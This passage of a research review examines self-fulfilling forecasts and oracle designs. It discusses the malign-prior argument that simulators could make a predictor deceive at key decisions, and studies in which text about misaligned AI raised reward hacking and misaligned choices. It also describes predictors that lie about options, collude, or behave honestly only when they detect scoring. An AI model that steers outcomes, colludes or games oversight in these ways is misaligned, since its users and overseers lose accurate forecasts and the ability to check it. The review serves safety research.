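0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52,

which is above 0.5 and starts the run. The bank then probably fails. The simulation hypothesis had predicted failure with certainty, so its weight rises to 0.2/0.52, or 38 percent. No simulator has to exist for this to happen. As Kosoy noted, a hypothesis becomes stronger when its predictions fulfill themselves.

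It is less clear why a good predictor would give the hypothesis any serious weight. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) describes how this might happen in Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every program and favors short ones. The method ignores running time, and some very short programs simulate whole universes. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of them, realize that someone elsewhere uses Solomonoff induction, and simulate that person's world. They would predict it accurately so that their program gained weight, then change their prediction just before an important decision.

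Xu argues that a program can turn treacherous without containing the treachery itself, because the beings inside it work out the plan for themselves. This is a reply to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that simply goes on predicting. Xu guesses that specifying the universe these beings live in could take 10 to 1,000 bytes, while picking out an important decision in our universe takes at least a million. If so, the extra universe adds little to the total length.

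*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) attributes the weakness to a lack of self-knowledge. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Under its prior, its data could come from anywhere, even the inside of a star, so the ordinary explanation needs extra bits to specify a machine that informs decisions. Simulators would be interested only in such machines, so the simulation hypothesis already implies much of this information. Byrnes's self-unaware oracle has the same problem. A predictor that assumed it was a computer people consult would have one less reason to favor the simulation hypothesis.

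Wyeth also lists what the argument requires:

- The simulators' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly quickly.
- Its inhabitants must have enormous computing power and care a great deal about influencing other universes.
- They may have to coordinate with rival simulators.
- The predictor's own universe must be computable, and preferably simple.

Even then, the hypothesis loses weight each time an important decision passes without interference. Wyeth finds no obvious flaw in the logic but guesses that the argument fails in practice.

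Rival simulators might also cancel out one another's influence. Xu replies that simplicity counts for so much that a single universe could dominate any given decision.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a stronger objection. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, so the beings inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but that approximation would favor fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe is very slow. The beings would also have to simulate a world containing a predictor that runs the program they live in. That simulation would fall behind, for the same reason that Alder can't finish an exact simulation of itself in time.

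A commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require an exact simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how to win its trust without simulating it. This is a good answer to the problem of falling behind, but it does less to explain why a practical predictor would give weight to such slow programs. A language model does too little computation for each piece of text to simulate a universe.

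A model could still reason about simulators without running a simulation. David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, contends that Solomonoff induction isn't essential and applies the argument to an oracle that people build. Hubinger and colleagues think the danger depends on what the model takes its data source to be. Simulated data are irrelevant to its predictions if it assumes a particular physical process, such as scraping the internet, but simulations are among the candidates if it considers any process that could have produced the data.

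Prompting can't show which of these a model has learned, since anything in a prompt could also appear in a simulation. A model could refuse to give in to simulators, as a person might with blackmail, but Hubinger and colleagues think this would require something closer to an agent than a predictor. They expect developers would have to inspect the model's internal workings.

### What a predictor gets wrong when it acts

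A predictor that imitates a capable agent may be much less capable than the agent. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons, and both apply even if the model predicts its training data perfectly. In each case, the model treats its own action as though someone from the training data had taken it.

The first is auto-suggestive delusion, which earlier researchers had identified. Suppose an expert trader can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and so profits from every purchase and every sale. A model learns from records of the trades but can't see what the expert saw. When the model acts as the trader, it buys or sells at random and expects a profit either way, because it takes its own purchase as evidence that the stock is about to rise. A language model can make the same mistake when it guesses the author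 of a paper, then treats its guess as evidence and becomes more confident in it.

The second is predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model acts as if a less competent agent will make its later moves. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Playing three diamonds always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses.

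Suppose we train a model on players who choose at random, then ask it for a winner's moves. Only a quarter of the players who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart, so the model starts with a diamond only one time in three. But whenever it does, it plays two more diamonds and wins. The one-in-four chance of winning after a diamond is correct for random players but too low for the model itself.

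Training the model on its own winning games fixes this. In the first round, a third of all games start with a diamond and win, and another third start with a heart and win. Half of the winning games therefore start with a diamond, so the retrained model plays a diamond first half the time. The next three rounds raise this share to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in finite games of this general kind, repeated retraining on successful runs converges on an optimal strategy, as long as the original model sometimes tries every move.

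They tested both repairs on small models. In one game, experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game. The correct settings of the other five changed from game to game, and only the experts could see them. The trained model wrongly predicted that the lock would open after it had guessed the last five. Retraining it on its own attempts, with the failures labeled, cut a measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. The model became hardly any better at opening the lock, succeeding 17.1 percent of the time instead of 16.3, but it predicted much more accurately whether it had succeeded.

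In the other test, a model learned from every possible game of tic-tac-toe and then played to win against a random opponent. Two rounds of retraining on its own games raised its average score as first player from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The measure of incoherence did not fall steadily, which is consistent with the proof, since it guarantees only that incoherence disappears in the limit.

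Correcting the delusion gives the model accurate information about what follows its own actions, which need not reward any outcome. Correcting the incoherence in the card game, however, means keeping the runs that won, which selects the model for its results. Consequence-invariant training would rule out that selection. Ordinary assistant training often uses a model's own outputs, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that this is partly why it makes models more capable agents. They also suggest deliberately leaving both flaws in place to limit the agents a model can simulate.

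### Does text about AI change how a model behaves?

A model trained on stories about scheming AI systems might learn that AI systems scheme, and then scheme when it plays an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion adjustable weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). The models differed mainly in their training text about AI. For one, the researchers removed most text about AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other) in high-stakes situations.

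They then put each model in the position of an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned. For example, it might have to choose between making its successor loyal to its developers' goals and making it loyal to its own. About 1,500 scenarios had no matching synthetic documents, which tested whether the effect went beyond the situations described. The models chose the misaligned option at these rates:

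| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The extra documents about misaligned AI made no difference in new scenarios. Choosing at random would give the misaligned option 50 percent of the time, so rates of 45 and 51 percent may reflect little preference either way. Removing text about AI helped in both sets of scenarios, which suggests that ordinary web text has some harmful influence.

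The good examples still helped after assistant training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with extra good examples chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Unexpectedly, the model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away later. They trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is far simpler than acting as an agent.

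In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about one particular AI, a fictional version of Claude. One set described a Claude that was prone to reward hacking, meaning that it got high scores in ways that defeated the purpose of a task. The other set described a Claude that never did this. Neither set contained demonstrations. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent with the first set and fell to 3.5 percent with the second, but one of the other models didn't reward hack more after training on the first set.

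Reasoning about how to get a high reward also rose in the largest model, from 0.5 to 7.3 percent. This increase matters more for a forecaster than the hacking itself, because text that describes AI systems as score-seekers might give a model a motive to use its influence. The experiment didn't test forecasting, and it used a very large amount of text on this one theme, up to 150 million tokens. Realistic assistant training also removed nearly all of the worst behavior, such as tampering with the tests that grade a program, and left only small increases in milder misbehavior.

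Text can also change how a model generalizes from later training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which misalignment emerged alongside reward hacking and persisted in agentic tasks after standard alignment training. Documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behavior eliminated the wider misalignment. The paper cites this as evidence that models learn characters from text and then play whichever one fits their later training.

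That explanation requires only imitation. Tice and colleagues told their models they were AI assistants, so a model could choose an option by predicting what the AI assistants described in its training data would do. Hu and colleagues' documents were about Claude, but a model could apply them by treating the assistant in a conversation as a Claude-like character. Neither experiment shows that a model represents itself as the system producing the answer.

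Training a model on text about its users can also change its behavior. *Social Priors* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on documents about people who use AI with antisocial intentions, and the model became more antisocial. Training the same model on some of Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AI did not reproduce the effect, so not every collection of text about bad AI has the same influence.

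The danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe requires only imitation, because a model that faithfully imitates a deceptive author can mislead people whether or not it identifies with that author. Self-location could still change whom the model imitates. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports Hubinger's warning that the problem may become far worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AI, because people have written much darker things about such systems than about chatbots.

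## Can questions be asked so that self-reference does no harm?

Users can ask a predictor questions whose correct answers don't depend on its predictions. For the ballot measure, where g(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, they could ask how likely the measure would be to pass if nobody saw a forecast. The answer is 0.25, whatever forecast is announced.

Researchers have also proposed asking separately about each action the reader might take, scoring several predictors against one another, and accepting a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Each proposal removes a different part of the problem but has a drawback.

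### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a counterfactual oracle, which receives a score only when nobody reads its answer. A random draw occasionally triggers an "erasure", in which an automated system hides the answer, waits for the event and scores the forecast. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

Suppose erasures happen one time in 100. If the oracle announces p for the ballot measure, its expected Brier loss is

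0.01 × [(p − 0.25)² + 0.25 × 0.75].

The second term in the brackets is constant, because an answer that nobody reads can't influence voters. The loss is therefore lowest at p = 0.25. People can read the forecast 99 times out of 100, but those occasions don't affect the oracle's score.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the company earned 70 percent of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6, so a reader who believed the forecast would underestimate the profit by almost a quarter. The self-consistent forecast is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

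The design also limits people to questions whose answers the automated system can check. A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when an erasure hides the forecast. The operators must also not ask a second oracle after an erasure. If they asked one about the ballot measure and published its answer of 0.25, the measure's chance of passing would be 0.30. The first oracle could predict this and answer 0.30, which would no longer be a forecast of what happens when no forecast is published.

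*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning, so the operators never have to discard a real answer.

Heitzig objects that all such questions describe the wrong world. Someone who has just read a forecast knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the forecast doesn't tell them what will happen now that they have read it.

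How much this matters depends on what the forecast is for. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask an oracle to identify risks want its predictions to be self-defeating. Suppose an outbreak has a 60 percent chance of spreading if nobody hears a warning, and publishing that figure makes people careful enough to halve the risk. A health minister deciding whether to issue a warning needs the 60 percent figure, but a hospital manager deciding how many beds to keep free after the warning needs the 30 percent figure, which the counterfactual oracle doesn't provide.

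### Worlds without other predictors

Hubinger and colleagues worry about asking a language model to assume that nobody reads its answer. People don't usually ignore a powerful predictor, so they think this prompt, like other unlikely ones, would raise the probability the model assigns to a deceptive AI being involved. They would rather describe people who have committed in advance to ignoring the forecast if a random number generator produces a certain number. That makes an ignored forecast less suspicious, but only if the model assigns a low probability to someone having tampered with the generator.

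A forecast can also have effects without anyone reading it. Suppose an investment fund has a model that is good at guessing what Alder would say about a company, and trades on those guesses. The trades would affect the share price even if Alder's answer were hidden. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the question probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI systems. That assumption is increasingly odd because, as *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out, building one oracle is evidence that others could exist.

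A commenter on *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* gives the example of asking how a person would be most likely to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a world with no superpredictors or artificial general intelligence. This seems a good use of the method, because a cure that works in that world should also work in ours. But a forecast of software wages in a world without AI would be nearly useless to anyone choosing a career.

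Hubinger and colleagues also consider asking only about the past. A predictor that models an event as already over will also model it as unaffected by the predictor's answer. But this restriction rules out most of the questions people want a forecaster to answer, including the founder's question about her startup.

### A forecast for each action

People often want a forecast to help them make a decision, so they could ask what would happen under each option. In Hudson's intensive care unit, no single published forecast of a patient's risk of death is correct, because a forecast above 70 percent triggers extra care, which lowers the risk from 90 percent to 20 percent. But the unit could ask for the risk with extra care and the risk without it. Both answers remain correct whatever the unit decides, because the forecasts affect the patient only through that decision.

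Separate forecasts also keep seemingly accurate predictions of low risk from misleading doctors about whom to treat first, a problem that *prediction performativity and potential outcomes* illustrates with pneumonia. Suppose patients with a certain condition usually survive because doctors treat them intensively. A forecaster trained on their records will call them low-risk, and a hospital that sends them home on that basis will endanger them. Separate forecasts with and without treatment would show the danger, as long as they describe the effects of treatment and not just which patients tend to receive it.

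The unit sees what happens only under the option it chooses, so it can never score the forecast for the other option. If the predictor reports the true risks of death, 20 percent with extra care and 90 percent without, the unit gives the extra care and the predictor's expected Brier loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Suppose it instead reports 95 percent with extra care and 90 percent without. The unit then withholds the care, so the false forecast is never tested, and the expected loss falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 even though the patient's risk of death is now 90 percent instead of 20.

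Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve this. Hudson builds on a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm about a single predictor advising someone who always takes the action with the most favorable forecast. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule, one that treats all outcomes alike, can guarantee that this person takes the action they would choose if they knew the truth.

In their example, the first of two actions has a 50 percent chance of a good outcome and the second has a 25 percent chance. The predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. An honest predictor leads the person to take the first action, and its expected score is

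0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693.

If it claims that the first action has only a 20 percent chance, the person takes the second. Its forecast for that action is honest, and its expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The lie improves the predictor's score and halves the chance of a good outcome.

Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that one way around the result is to let the predictor choose the action and reward it in proportion to how good the outcome is. The intensive care unit could reward survival, for instance. But as Hudson points out, this method requires people to specify how much they value each outcome, which is notoriously hard. It also rewards the predictor for bringing outcomes about, which most people who want a pure predictor are trying to avoid.

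Another way is to take every action some of the time. Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that this can make honesty optimal. Suppose the unit randomly withholds extra care from one patient in 100, whatever the forecasts, and weights those patients' scores by 100 and the other patients' scores by 100/99. Both forecasts then count equally on average, so the predictor can't avoid a bad score by giving a forecast that leads the unit to reject an option. However, for every 1,000 patients, the unit would withhold extra care from ten and cause about seven extra deaths. Nobody should accept even a tiny probability of some actions, such as releasing a dangerous pathogen.

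A list of actions may also be too coarse. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. A prediction that the diner won't enjoy the meal might lead them to order a cheaper dish, which makes the prediction come true. Public forecasts have a larger version of this problem. Someone could ask how likely the ballot measure is to pass if its supporters turn out in large numbers, and the answer would still hold after it was published. But nobody controls the turnout, and a forecast of the turnout could again change it.

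### Making predictors compete

Hudson proposes asking two predictors and scoring each by how much it beats the other. If their ordinary proper scores are s₁ and s₂, the first predictor receives s₁ − s₂ and the second receives s₂ − s₁. If their forecasts are equally good, steering the decision maker towards a predictable action raises both ordinary scores equally, so neither predictor gains.

When the predictors disagree about an action, the decision maker must also believe the more favorable forecast. Suppose both predictors forecast a 95 percent risk if the intensive care unit gives extra care. The unit withholds the care, and both predictors receive zero. If one of them switches to the true figure of 20 percent, the unit gives the care. That predictor's expected Brier loss is then 0.16, while its rival's is 0.75² + 0.16 = 0.7225. The predictor that switched wins by 0.5625, so the shared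 false forecast is not stable.

The favorable rule doesn't reward false optimism either. A predictor that put the risk without extra care at 10 percent would lead the unit to withhold that care, then score 0.8² = 0.64 worse than a rival that had honestly reported 90 percent.

Hudson proves that this works in general if the predictors all know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision maker takes the action they would have chosen with full information, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions may be wrong, but lying about them brings no benefit, and a large enough lie lets a rival gain. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule achieves this, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

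The method can handle long lists of actions. The decision maker can split the list in half, request a forecast for the best choice from each half, and repeat with the better half. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 actions, so the decision maker can more easily ask about individual dishes as well as restaurants.

Competition can also help with a single published forecast. Suppose a second predictor sees the published figure p, works out how people will react and privately forecasts g(p). Both face the same uncertainty about the event, so it cancels out when we subtract one Brier loss from the other. The published forecast's expected disadvantage is

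(p − g(p))².

For the ballot measure, this makes 1/3, rather than 0, the best forecast to publish. But for Heitzig's startup, the disadvantage is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The predictor no longer gains by choosing the more predictable future, but it still has to choose between futures.

Hudson tested competition in the simulation that rewarded a predictor for influencing a simulated person's choice among eight actions. One version scored the predictor against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. The other randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts, then scored them against each other.

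Both versions became more accurate across all eight actions, and the simulated person's choices kept improving. Neither improvement lasted without competition. For a predictor that had already learned to manipulate, the version with two different forecasts worked better than removing the reward for influence, while the version with identical forecasts worked about as well as removing it. These results held when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts instead of believing the more favorable ones, or compared more than two at a time. Still, the simulation is tiny, and it doesn't show how two capable forecasters would behave if they understood the game.

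The theorem's main weakness is that it assumes the predictors are equally well informed. Suppose one predictor knows the true risks in the intensive care unit, and the other knows nothing and always says 50 percent, for a Brier loss of 0.25. The unit averages their forecasts, which Hudson proves is also safe with two equally informed predictors. If the informed predictor is honest, the averages are 35 percent with extra care and 70 percent without. The unit gives the care, and the informed predictor wins by 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If it instead claims a 95 percent risk with extra care, that average rises to 72.5 percent. The unit then withholds the care, and the informed predictor wins by 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. So the old incentive returns when one predictor knows enough more than the other. Using two copies of one model would reduce the difference in knowledge, but it would make another problem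 more likely.

That problem is collusion. Two predictors that care only about their scores have nothing to gain from a deal, because their scores always add up to zero. But if both want the unit to withhold care for some other reason, they can both claim a 95 percent risk and still score zero, just as they would have if both had been honest. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such a goal. Cooperation can also be useful. Hudson shows that with three or more predictors and averaged forecasts, a group can profit by exposing a dishonest member that no single rival could correct. This works only if the group wants higher scores more than it wants the outcome the lie would produce.

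### Answering with a set

Heitzig proposes still asking what will happen after people hear the answer, but letting the oracle answer with a set of probabilities. In the startup example, the founder's baseline chance of success, if the oracle says nothing, is 0.4. The self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, but 0.8 is unstable. If the oracle first announces slightly less than 0.8 and keeps correcting its forecast, the forecasts fall to 0.1. If it starts slightly above 0.8, they rise to 0.9.

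A natural first requirement is that the announced set contain the resulting probability. This is too weak, because the oracle could still choose the set containing only 0.1, the set containing only 0.9 or the useless answer "between 0 and 1".

Heitzig therefore imagines a reader who hears the set, narrows it down to some of its values and acts as though the oracle had announced only those. The set must contain the probability that would result from each way of narrowing it, and nothing else. If f(C′) is the probability after a reader acts on the smaller set C′, the condition for an answer C is

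C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The empty set, which corresponds to giving no answer, is a subset of every set, so the baseline is always included. Enlarging a set adds subsets and removes none, so it can only add results. The Knaster-Tarski theorem then guarantees that one set satisfying the condition is contained in all the others. Heitzig calls this set the least fixed point and would have the oracle report it.

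Code can build this set from the bottom up. A founder who hears no prediction has a 0.4 chance. Hearing 0.4 lowers it to 0.31, hearing 0.31 lowers it to about 0.23, and so on towards 0.1. The code adds each result to the set, along with the chances that result from hearing combinations of values already in it, until it finds no new values.

This works even for the intensive care unit, where no single forecast is self-consistent. Suppose the unit gives no extra care without a forecast, so the baseline risk is 0.9. A forecast of 0.9 leads the unit to give extra care, which lowers the risk to 0.2. A forecast of 0.2 leads it to give no extra care, so the risk is 0.9 again. If extra care is all-or-nothing, the answer is the set {0.2, 0.9}. Conditional forecasts provide the same two numbers but also identify which one goes with extra care.

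In the startup example, Heitzig assumes that a vague answer unsettles the founder and pulls her chance of success towards 0.4. The least fixed point then consists of the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered separate values up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because a process that starts at 0.4 drifts down and never reaches them. Heitzig also defines an even-handed answer, the smallest set that satisfies the condition and includes the baseline and every self-consistent figure. Here, that set is the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90.

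The answer can be simpler if the oracle may report only ranges without gaps. Heitzig proves that the answer then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent figure that repeated correction would reach, provided that three conditions hold. Higher forecasts must never lower the event's probability, small changes in a forecast must never make that probability jump, and the reaction to a set must always fall within the range of reactions to its individual values (the no-overshoot condition). For a startup that met all three, the answer would be 0.1 to 0.4. The founder in the worked example doesn't quite meet the no-overshoot condition, because vagueness itself affects her.

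Whether such a wide answer is useful depends on the decision. If the founder needs only a 5 percent chance of success to make the startup worthwhile, she should go ahead under either range. If she needs a 50 percent chance, she should decide against it when the range is 0.1 to 0.4, but a range of 0.1 to 0.9 doesn't settle the question. She can still learn from the wider range that success depends heavily on what she and her investors come to believe, so she could try to secure their commitment before deciding. She could also act on the 0.9, but the guarantee holds only if everyone narrows the set in the same way. If her investors act on the 0.1, neither figure is guaranteed to be right.

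Wide answers may be more useful to a scaffold that has to decide whether to release something. Heitzig suggests replacing a single estimate of harm with a range and paying attention to its upper end. With a threshold of 5 percent, for example, the scaffold could release an answer with an estimated risk of 1 to 3 percent, withhold one at 10 to 30 percent, and refer one at 1 to 30 percent to a person.

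The people who pick the oracle's rule still choose among futures, although the oracle no longer does. Under Heitzig's formula for the founder's reactions, hearing "0.1 to 0.4" would give her a 22 percent chance of success, while hearing "0.1 to 0.9" would give her 41 percent. Heitzig accepts that choosing between the smallest answer and the even-handed one is a real decision, but people would make it once, in advance, without knowing which startup it would affect. That is considerably better than letting a capable system decide case by case.

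The method also needs estimates of how people would react to answers the oracle never gives. Only the announced answer produces an outcome to learn from, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to the others.

### If the predictor already pursues outcomes

All these methods reduce the incentive to steer outcomes for a predictor that optimizes its score. A predictor that already optimizes for the outcome itself is harder to keep from steering.

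Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle for a predictor that will do anything for reward, and it works for such a predictor if nobody can tamper with the automated scoring. But suppose the predictor also wants the ballot measure to fail. Announcing 0 instead of 0.25 lowers the measure's chance from 0.30 to 0.20 whenever people read the forecast. With erasures one time in 100, the lie adds only 0.01 × 0.25² = 0.000625 to the expected loss. The predictor would therefore lie if it valued the measure's defeat at more than about 0.006 points of Brier score. More frequent erasures would increase the expected penalty for lying, but they would also leave people with fewer forecasts to read. If the predictor could tell when an erasure was coming, it could be honest then and lie the rest of the time without penalty.

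Asking a single predictor for conditional forecasts offers no protection, because it can lie about any option it wants people to reject. Competition between predictors helps if they have different goals, since each can gain by exposing the other's lies, but it fails if they share a goal and trust each other to keep lying.

Heitzig's rule leaves the oracle no choice of answer, but it relies on a network's estimates of how people would react. If the network gave a false baseline of 0.85 for the startup instead of 0.4, repeated correction would lead up to 0.9, and the range would be 0.85 to 0.9. The only way to check the baseline would be to leave similar questions unanswered and see what happened.

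Isolating the predictor doesn't solve the problem either. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* cites an argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating an oracle gives little assurance of safety if its goals conflict with those of its users. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, must choose from a list of answers that people consider safe, perhaps only "yes" and "no". The design's safety doesn't depend on the oracle's motives, because the oracle has no way to send a persuasive message.

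The protection disappears if people combine answers carelessly. Suppose they trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 different answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs 10 bits. If two oracles each supply half of the message, the combined message could be dangerous even if each half is harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. For the same reason, each oracle must maximize only the reward for its current answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over several questions.

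Even a short answer can determine an outcome. For example, answering "yes" when asked whether a bank will fail could start a run on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not people hear it. To identify those questions, people need to know how the audience would react, and they can't safely rely on the predictor they distrust to tell them.
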